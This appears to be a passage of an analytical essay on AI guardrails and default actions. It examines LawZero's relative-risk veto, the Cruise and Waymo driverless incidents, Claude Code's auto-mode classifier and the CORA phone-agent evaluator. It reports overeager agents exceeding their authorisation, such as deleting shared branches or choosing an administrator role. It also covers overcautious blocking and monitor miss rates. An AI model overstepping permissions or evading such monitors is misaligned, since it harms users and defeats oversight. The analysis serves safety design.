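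At α = 1, the guardrail allows an action to raise a 10% risk to about 23%, but a one-in-a-million risk only to about 2.7 in a million. Under the break-even condition, the first increase is acceptable only if the benefit is worth at least 13% of L, while a benefit of two millionths of L is enough for the second. A fixed α thus allows much more added harm where the background risk is already high, even though a high background risk does not make an action more beneficial.

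In the third case in the table, the action adds ten percentage points to the probability of H, about 11,000 times as much as the action in the second case. If H is the same event in both cases, the guardrail allows the action that causes far more expected harm and blocks the other.

This matters less if H is a catastrophe that is very unlikely without the AI system. If H would cause a loss of a billion, the second action adds 9,000 in expected loss, which outweighs a benefit of 1,000. If the loss would be a million, the action adds only 9, so blocking it would forfeit a net benefit of 991.

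Comparing two estimates also makes some forecasting errors harmless. If the Predictor overestimates two small risks by the same factor, the factor cancels out and the decision stays the same, whereas that error could change a decision based on a fixed threshold. But if the Predictor overestimates r alone by a factor of three, the log-odds rise by 1.10, which at α = 1 is enough to block an action that adds no risk. An error of that size would be unsurprising for events with a probability of around one in a million.

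Clipping can remove such errors, because a larger ε makes the guardrail ignore meaningless differences between tiny probabilities, but it can also hide a real increase in the risk of a catastrophe. If ε is one in 10,000, both probabilities in the second case become one in 10,000, so the change in log-odds is zero and the action passes even if it really does raise the risk tenfold. At α = 1, the guardrail still blocks the action only if ε is no larger than about 3.7 in a million.

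### When abstaining is not safe

The comparison assumes that abstaining is the conservative option. In Remark 5.10, Bengio and colleagues leave contexts where abstaining carries risk for separate analysis and add that agents need a conservative default action or policy.

The assumption is reasonable for many questions, since someone who asks for a forecast and gets none is usually no worse off. But stopping an agent in the middle of a task may leave people worse off. If the agent has taken a database offline to repair it and the guardrail blocks the next step, the database stays offline. The default has to cover such cases, and it may need to vary with how much of the task the agent has completed.

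The choice of default can change the decision. Suppose an agent proposes a repair that would leave a 4% chance of data loss, and α is 0.5.

| Default | Chance of data loss under the default | Change in log-odds from the repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | −0.98 | Pass |
| Wait for an engineer | 5% | −0.23 | Pass |
| Run a tested recovery program | 2% | +0.71 | Block |

If only data loss matters, all three decisions are right, because the repair is better than doing nothing or waiting and worse than the recovery program. But the guardrail has to compare the repair with the default that the system would actually use. If it estimated the risk of doing nothing when a block would start the recovery program, it would approve the repair and double the chance of data loss.

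Other guardrails illustrate possible defaults for agents. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's guardrail lets a blocked agent revise its proposal. *DreamGuard* (2026) adds a third decision, "hold", for cases where the evidence is uncertain or risk has accumulated over several steps. A hold interrupts the agent and triggers a conservative intervention. Either approach could do less harm than abandoning the task, though both take time.

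### A score of zero for doing nothing

The threshold α applies to one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues also define a score for a whole deployment. The score is the log-odds of H when the system runs with its guardrail minus the log-odds of H when the system abstains from every query, or zero if that difference is negative. They call a Predictor dangerous if its score is above a separate limit, A_safe.

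A system that always abstains scores exactly zero, because the two quantities are the same. This holds even if abstaining leaves a 90% chance of the harmful event H. A system that lowers the chance of H from 10% to 4% has a difference of −0.98, which also becomes zero, so it scores no better than a system that does nothing.

This follows from the purpose of the score, which is to measure only the harm that an AI system adds. Bengio and colleagues do not need to assume anything about the background risk, and a system that cannot influence H gets a zero, as it should. The score can help assess whether a Predictor makes the world more dangerous, but not which of two systems would prevent more harm.

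Preventing harm counts in one limited way. The score compares the whole deployment with constant abstention, so a release that reduces the risk of H can offset another that raises it. Once the total falls to zero, further reductions do not improve the score.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose a system makes 100 releases, each of which raises the log-odds of H by 0.05 and so passes at α = 1. If the increases add together, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises a one-in-a-million risk to about one in 6,700. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole deployment as an extra condition that designers must check or assume. They suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, either with a fixed limit for each or with a budget that the system uses up as it goes.

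Both methods make the guardrail stricter as the deployment gets longer. If A_safe is 1 and there are 100 releases, each may raise the log-odds by only 0.01, or the odds by about 1%. A running budget is more flexible, since a release that adds no risk would leave more of the budget for the others. But the guardrail has no information about which releases are valuable, so a series of trivial answers could use up the budget before someone asks an important question.

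### What the named event leaves out

The relative rule counts a harm of omission only if it is part of H. For example, a repair might have a 2% risk of deleting customer records. If leaving the fault alone has a 5% risk of deleting them, the repair lowers the log-odds by 0.95 and passes. If the fault would instead delete no records but stop the company from paying its staff, an H that covers only the loss of records leaves out the harm to staff. The guardrail then compares a 2% risk with a risk of zero and blocks the repair at α = 1 unless ε is very large.

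Designers could define H more broadly, but then it would combine harms of very different sizes. For example, a dam might have a 5% chance of bursting and destroying a town. Opening the gates would prevent this but would almost certainly flood two empty fields. If H is "land downstream floods", opening the gates raises its probability from 5% to almost 100%, so the guardrail blocks the action. If H is "the dam bursts", the guardrail allows it. Because H either happens or does not, it cannot represent how much worse a destroyed town is than a flooded field, so the designers would have to anticipate the conflict when they define H.

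Under the relative rule, as under a fixed threshold, benefits other than preventing H do not affect the decision. Like any veto, the rule also cannot help when an agent overlooks a repair that would cut a 10% risk to 4%.

The Scaffold may choose between outputs, as well as veto them, only when a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. For example, if a trusted system publishes a 70% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast accurate, but a published forecast of 2% may also prove accurate because it keeps them calm. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of H, provided it follows explicit rules that people can audit. This could prevent a bank failure that a simple veto would not. But the Scaffold may choose only among forecasts that remain accurate once people have seen them, and it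 may not look for new plans for an agent.

### Accuracy, safety and usefulness

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the 2026 paper, LawZero claims there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". In the paper, accuracy means that the Predictor's answers are close to the probabilities that its data and prior support. Safety means that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, one whose deployment score is above A_safe.

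Bengio and colleagues expect training for accuracy to make dangerous patterns of error in a Predictor less likely, because training penalises every error in the pattern. They give the example of a chatbot that causes severe mental-health harm to 100 previously healthy users. This might require 100 wrongly approved replies for each user, or 10,000 errors that all underestimate harm. If 1% of similarly accurate Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

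Bengio and colleagues' theorem limits the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor. They group possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. The claim also depends on whether training keeps the Predictor free of goals.

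Even if the claim is correct, there can still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A perfectly accurate Predictor would add no risk and help nobody if its Scaffold withheld every answer. With a less extreme Scaffold, the guardrail would still block the action in the second case of the first table, no matter how accurate its forecasts were or how great the benefit. Lowering α prevents more harm from releases, but it also blocks more actions whose benefits would have justified their risks.

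Until its forecasts are good, a cautious guardrail is likely to block many useful actions. Better forecasts would reduce these false blocks. For safety-critical uses, Bengio and colleagues recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large. That advice suits questions that can wait, but in a new kind of emergency, people may need to act urgently while uncertainty is still large.

Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, says in the press release that Scientist AI will block other AI systems' actions if it judges that they may cause harm. The theorem addresses the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It does not show that blocking these actions would do more good than harm, and LawZero says that it does not cover honest one-off mistakes or the safety of larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. A Predictor could satisfy the theorem and still, as part of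 a guardrail, stop an agent from making an urgent repair.

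## Driverless cars whose safe response is to stop

LawZero assumes that abstaining is the conservative option. Road vehicles are a good test of that assumption because a car that stops on the road can block other people.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Roboticists studied a version of this problem long before driverless taxis carried passengers. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a robot moving through a crowd rejects paths that seem likely to end in a collision. Once the crowd is dense enough, the robot rejects every path forward, so it stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

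Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty about where people will move has little to do with why robots freeze in crowds. A robot that can't be sure where each person will be in a few seconds does keep clear of a wide area around everyone, and in a crowd those areas cover all the ground. But according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even a robot that knows everyone's exact trajectory can freeze if it has no model of how people cooperate with it. People get through crowds because others step aside, and a robot that doesn't expect this may find no gap wide enough.

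The remedy was to predict the movements of the robot and the crowd together, so that the forecast for each path accounts for people making room for the robot. Suppose a path passes five people, each with a 3% chance of colliding with the robot if nobody gives way. The chance of at least one collision is about 14%. If people step aside 99 times out of 100, the chance falls to about 0.15%, and the path now meets a 1% limit that it failed before. However, a robot that relies on people to step aside may hit someone who has not noticed it.

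Better prediction of this kind can get a frozen robot moving again, but stopping can still be dangerous. A planner that stops because every path failed its test has not compared the risk of stopping with that of the least risky path.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping in the lane or somewhere out of traffic. Stopping in the lane is quick but leaves the car as an obstacle. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep moving, possibly using the sensors or software that caused the problem. The safer option depends on the situation.

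Driverless cars plan their own manoeuvres, so they do more than propose actions for an evaluator to veto. But they still need a default response, and two incidents in San Francisco show how that default can go wrong.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi slowed only slightly before hitting her. Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

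The Cruise car then stopped, but started moving again with the woman trapped underneath, according to Luu's notes on the report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. Cruise said the car had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact, so it pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors led it to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop, as Fox Business reported.

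Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side collision, because it clears the lane. But if clearing the lane is worth 1 and dragging a person causes a loss of 10,000, pulling over is worthwhile only when the chance that somebody is under the car or in its way is below one in 10,000. When a car has just hit a pedestrian and can't locate her, the chance is far higher than that.

Pulling over also depended on perception that had already failed. A fallback should need as little correct information as possible, and staying put would have needed almost none. The incident is therefore evidence against pulling over automatically, not against stopping.

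California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to Cruise's statement, which TipRanks reposted, one reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise paused its driverless service in all markets and that its chief executive resigned. The company later ceased operations. Because the DMV was also responding to the lack of disclosure, these consequences do not show how it judged the manoeuvre alone.

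### Hundreds of cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services (Waymo, 2026).

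A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer. Answers usually come promptly, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their normal volume and answers slowed down, leaving some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

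Delays can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If ten remote operators each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes about five minutes to answer. These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not disclosed its ratio of cars to remote operators.

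Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure counts stops, and there were almost two per car on average. The total also overstates the number of stops caused by dark traffic signals, because some had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers.

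The effects on emergency services appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments as well. It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three directly affected the fire department:

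- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units.
- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire in Chinatown, although another unit had already arrived.

In seven of the 42 incidents, public transport vehicles were blocked, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. During the Chinatown fire, San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

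The city acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of stopped cars from those of the power cut. Most of the extra emergency calls that day were unrelated to driverless cars, but the city's staff were too busy to record every obstruction, so the count is probably too low. The backlog can't explain everything, because firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests that Waymo describes.

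### Why the cost of stopping rises

A brief wait at a dark signal is easy to justify because D, the expected loss under the default in the break-even formula, is tiny for one car that gets an answer within seconds. D grows if the wait is long, other cars are also waiting, or somebody urgently needs to get past. The following invented cases assume that a car crossing without confirmation has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing, and that a crash causes a loss of 10,000. Crossing then has an expected loss of 1, and its only advantage is avoiding the loss from waiting.

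| Situation | Loss from waiting (D) | Break-even probability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within seconds | 0.1 | 0.001% | Wait |
| Ten-minute wait on a quiet street | 0.5 | 0.005% | Wait |
| Ten-minute wait, with other stopped cars blocking nearby streets | 5 | 0.05% | Cross |
| Ambulance stuck behind the car | 100 | 1% | Cross |

A power cut also raises the chance of a crash, because human drivers may behave unpredictably at dark junctions. If that risk were high enough, waiting would be right even in the third case. But a rule of always waiting for confirmation doesn't account for either change. Waymo introduced the rule "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and found it effective in smaller outages.

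The Cruise manoeuvre was dangerous even when only one car performed it. The individual Waymo stops were mostly defensible, and much of the harm came from so many cars stopping at once on the same streets and waiting for the same group of assistants. In both incidents the default response was itself an action that could cause harm, and somebody needed to estimate that risk as they would for any other action.

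Testing one car at a time would not show how a fleet behaves when hundreds of cars stop together. A fleet would need a limit on its stops, like LawZero's risk budget for a whole deployment, and the limit could account for how many cars were already waiting in the same area.

### Changes since the power cut

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more information and lets them cross with fewer confirmations. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising urgent problems. It did not disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

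These changes may not be enough for a larger emergency. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. An earthquake could also cut off the cars' communications, so the default of consulting a human might fail just when thousands of cars needed it.

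Two later events suggest that dealing with unusual signals is only part of the task. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm in November and paused service as streets flooded. The Machine Record reported that one car still blocked a flooded junction, but taking cars off the road early limits how many can stop in the wrong place.

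California's regulators have also made the default of stopping less harmful. In April 2026, the DMV adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local officials keep driverless cars out of certain areas during emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. A 30-second answer would have saved dispatchers much of their time on hold, but the car would still have had to move.

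The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions, and its staff approved an expansion of the service in August. San Diego's public transport operator had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco power cut. In the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled this objection outside the scope of their review because the DMV is responsible for the cars' safe operation on public roads.

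### How often stopping is right

None of this means that driverless cars should generally stop less, since a needless stop usually delays somebody by a few minutes, while driving on can kill. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Kelety's (2026) *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that the DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Nobody was injured in the November construction zone incident, but driving into a work zone is clearly a worse error than waiting outside it.

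The available crash data also support Waymo's generally cautious driving. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) repeats the company's claim that it has 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

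However, these figures reflect everything the cars do, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from stopping when in doubt. They also include only crashes, so they leave out a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, even if the patient dies as a result. The figures are good evidence that the cars avoid collisions, but a company that used them to decide how readily its cars should stop would miss most of the harm that stopping can do.

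Under the freeway ban, some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. If Waymo's claimed safety advantage held on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries among those passengers than it prevents. But the claimed advantage is an average across all of Waymo's driverless trips, so it is weak evidence of the danger to a road crew when a car enters a closed lane. The DMV still lets Waymo operate on surface streets and will review the ban once the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

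## Automatic approval of actions in a coding assistant

Wrongly blocking a software agent may do much less harm than wrongly stopping a car, because the agent can usually try something else, while the car often has to wait for help. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, edits files, runs commands on the user's computer and calls online services. In its "auto mode", a language model approves or blocks these actions in place of the user. Anthropic has published error rates for this evaluator.

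### Approving everything or checking nothing

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve every file change and command. The user was the evaluator, and the agent did nothing until the user answered. Users therefore couldn't start a large task and leave it running. This was the main complaint that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) addressed when it introduced the mode in March.

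Users had two ways to avoid the prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage, but a sandbox needs new configuration for each capability and interferes with tasks that use the network. They could also start Claude Code with the "dangerously skip permissions" option, which needs no configuration and turns off the prompts altogether.

Constant prompts also lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they are willing to object, although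 a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Many people stopped reviewing commands individually. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. About 5% of people who used Claude Code from a command line had written a rule approving every shell command, and another 43% had approved programs such as Python that can run almost anything. This is displacement within a single product, where users can leave the guarded setting even more easily than they can switch to another company's model.

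Some of these users were still supervising the agent. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to intervening when something went wrong, which works for a badly written function but is too late to prevent a database from being deleted.

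### What the classifier judges

In auto mode, routine actions such as reading a file go ahead without a check. For riskier actions, a classifier decides whether the user authorised the action. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, looks for exceptions, and then checks whether the user's words cover it. Anything the agent decides by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

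In one example from Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of code kept alongside the main one, and the agent tried to delete branches it found on a shared server. The classifier is designed to block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In another case, a user asked the agent to cancel a job, and the agent chose the one with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else.

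Checking authorisation relies on people to judge whether an action is beneficial, since somebody who asks for an action presumably thinks it is worth doing. But users can only authorise what they have thought of. For example, an agent may notice a failing backup that nobody has asked it to repair while it is working on something else, even though the repair would do a lot of good.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without the results, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it invented. It also can't read an error log, which may be the only evidence that leaving a fault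 alone would cause a large loss. In the break-even formula, that evidence would raise D, the expected loss under the default.

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Later changes gave the classifier better information about what an action could damage. When a command might discard unsaved work, the classifier's input now shows whether any exists. The classifier also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. But Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

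### Fewer false blocks, more missed harms

The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, told to err on the side of blocking, checks every action that reaches the classifier. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again, reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages on its employees' actions and on a set of synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Classifier | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Missed, 52 real overeager actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
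|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is meant to help but goes further than the user would approve. The 52 examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. With so few examples, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

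The reasoning stage greatly reduces false blocks but lets through more dangerous actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then over 10,000 actions the reasoning stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more overeager action. This is worthwhile if an overeager action does less harm than 780 false blocks, which would waste six and a half hours at 30 seconds each. Deleting a scratch folder would do less harm than that, but deleting a production database could do far more, so the same setting can't suit both.

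The quick filter alone might also protect people less than expected from its miss rate. It would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions, or about 17 in 200, and some users would probably go back to skipping all checks.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running with no user to ask, the process ends.

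Letting the agent retry after a veto can recover value that the veto alone would lose. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Blocking that choice was right, but a narrower role would have been enough. The agent could look for that role, so the classifier did not have to find it.

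According to Anthropic, a false block makes the agent retry once, after which it usually finds another way. If so, D is small and a fairly cautious classifier does little harm. But D can be much larger in a long run that nobody is watching. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes. If mistaken blocks had forced the agent to ask for help at 11 p.m., most of the night's work would have waited until he woke up.

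Even a low error rate per action can easily produce a false block over a long run. If an evaluator wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 harmless actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

| Harmless actions checked | Expected false blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
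| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

Independence matters even more for the rule about three consecutive blocks. If errors were independent, the chance of three false blocks in a row during 200 actions would be about one in 80,000. But a retry is likely to resemble the action the classifier just rejected. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false block, the chance that the run would stop for the user would be about 18%. The 50% is invented, and Anthropic's posts give no rate for retries, but the example shows why the 0.4% false-block rate is not enough to predict how often a long run stops.

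Gusto, a company that makes payroll and personnel software, found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. If every denial had been false and the 0.4% rate applied, that would correspond to about 26 checked actions per session. Vorwerck does not separate correct blocks from false ones or say how long the sessions were. She presents the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but a count of denials can't establish that. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he encountered made sense, but he is a single user in an account of satisfied customers.

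The false-block rate also depends heavily on the kind of request. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 31.9% among the 160 actions that the classifier judged on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since it measured the 0.4% false-block rate. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with simulated attacks, and the changes that followed cut the share of missed attacks from 12% to 7%. The August announcement gives no new false-block rate, so the effect of those changes on harmless actions is unclear.

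### Comparing the classifier with human reviewers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
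|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of approval fatigue than the overall approval rate. Still, the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Developers are probably more careful with their own projects. The planted commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch, because a clearly dangerous command that nobody requested is easier to judge than an overeager one that partly matches the user's request. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show which reviewer would block more harmless ones.

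Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, which counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

The difference could partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and some customers follow that advice. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches from auto mode to checking each command himself when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if manual review is safer for any given task.

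The same problem affects the reported gain in output. At companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). People had to choose the mode at that stage, and those who did may already have been more productive or had work that was easier to delegate. Comparing the same people before and after they switched would be more convincing. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, but the mode is designed to remove interruptions, so this is weak evidence that people get more useful work from it.

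Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what users would do otherwise. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on skipping all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. Suppose dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, and a quarter of sessions have no checks. Even if reviewers caught every dangerous action in the other sessions, 25% of all dangerous actions would go through, compared with 17% if everybody used the classifier. If the reviewers were as inattentive as the paid testers, about 90% would go through.

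This calculation probably exaggerates the benefit, because some people who skip checks do so in isolated environments where the agent can do little damage. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends skipping checks only in such environments. The benefit also depends on persuading the others to switch to auto mode. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it became the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Careful reviewers who accept the new default may lose some protection, so it would be best to move people who skip checks to auto mode without moving careful reviewers.

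Some customers already adjust the setting to the stakes. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but approves each comment himself when Claude reviews a colleague's work. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured the classifier not to approve messages to other people. In effect, these users estimate the potential loss from each kind of action, and a single fixed threshold can't reflect those differences.

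### Feedback and calibrated thresholds

Anthropic's posts do not report how often a blocked agent goes on to finish its task. Two small academic studies did measure task completion.

Reasons and retries made little difference in the trial by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, where the agent completed no more tasks safely with the evaluator than without it. The agent could complete the tasks before the researchers added hazards, so lack of ability does not explain the result. Feedback could not help when the evaluator noticed nothing wrong. In a separate test, four evaluators judged individual actions from the hazardous tasks, and none was right more than 57% of the time.

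Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, tested an evaluator for agents that operate mobile phones. It scores the risk of each action and blocks those above a threshold. To set the threshold, the designers choose a harm budget α, the largest acceptable share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. They then take n actions that people or software have already labelled as harmful or harmless, and use the highest threshold for which

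(H + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where H is the number of harmful actions that the threshold would let through. With 1,075 labelled actions and a budget of 5%, H can be at most 52. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful. If new actions resemble the labelled ones, the expected share of harmful executed actions stays within the budget, even if the risk scores are poor estimates of probability.

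When an action is blocked, a second model examines it and decides whether the agent should reconsider, ask the user or stop. When Feng and colleagues replaced this model with simple rules, the share of harmful executed actions rose from around 4–5% to more than 8%.

On 20 harmless tasks, an agent called AutoGLM completed 6 without CORA and 8 with it. Feng and colleagues suggest that being told to reconsider helped the agent correct mistaken taps. That is plausible, but two extra tasks could easily be chance. CORA also may not have been the only difference between the runs, because the results table labels the run without it a "previous setting". Their much higher "Goal Achievement Rate" of about 80% measures the share of steps carried out, not tasks completed.

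CORA's false alarm rate varied widely between tests. On 150 harmless phone tasks written for the study, it intervened in 0.42% of steps, close to Anthropic's false-block rate. On the MobileRisk benchmark, it raised a false alarm in 54% of the safe cases. Calibration keeps harm within a budget but does not ensure that the blocked actions were harmful.

It also does not ensure that the permitted actions were worth the risk. Feng and colleagues compared the calibrated threshold with several fixed ones in a test on 1,075 actions with a 5% budget. Their reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

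| Threshold | Actions carried out | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 922 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 957 | 20 |
| 0.952 (calibrated) | 967 | 26 |

Feng and colleagues prefer the calibrated threshold because it lets the agent carry out the most actions within the budget. But it permits only ten more actions than a threshold of 0.9, and six of those are harmful. If blocking does no harm, permitting the ten is worthwhile only if their average benefit exceeds 60% of the loss from a harmful action. That seems unlikely when the harm is a mistaken payment or a leaked photograph, especially since a block may only mean asking the user to confirm.

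## Security responders who changed models after being refused

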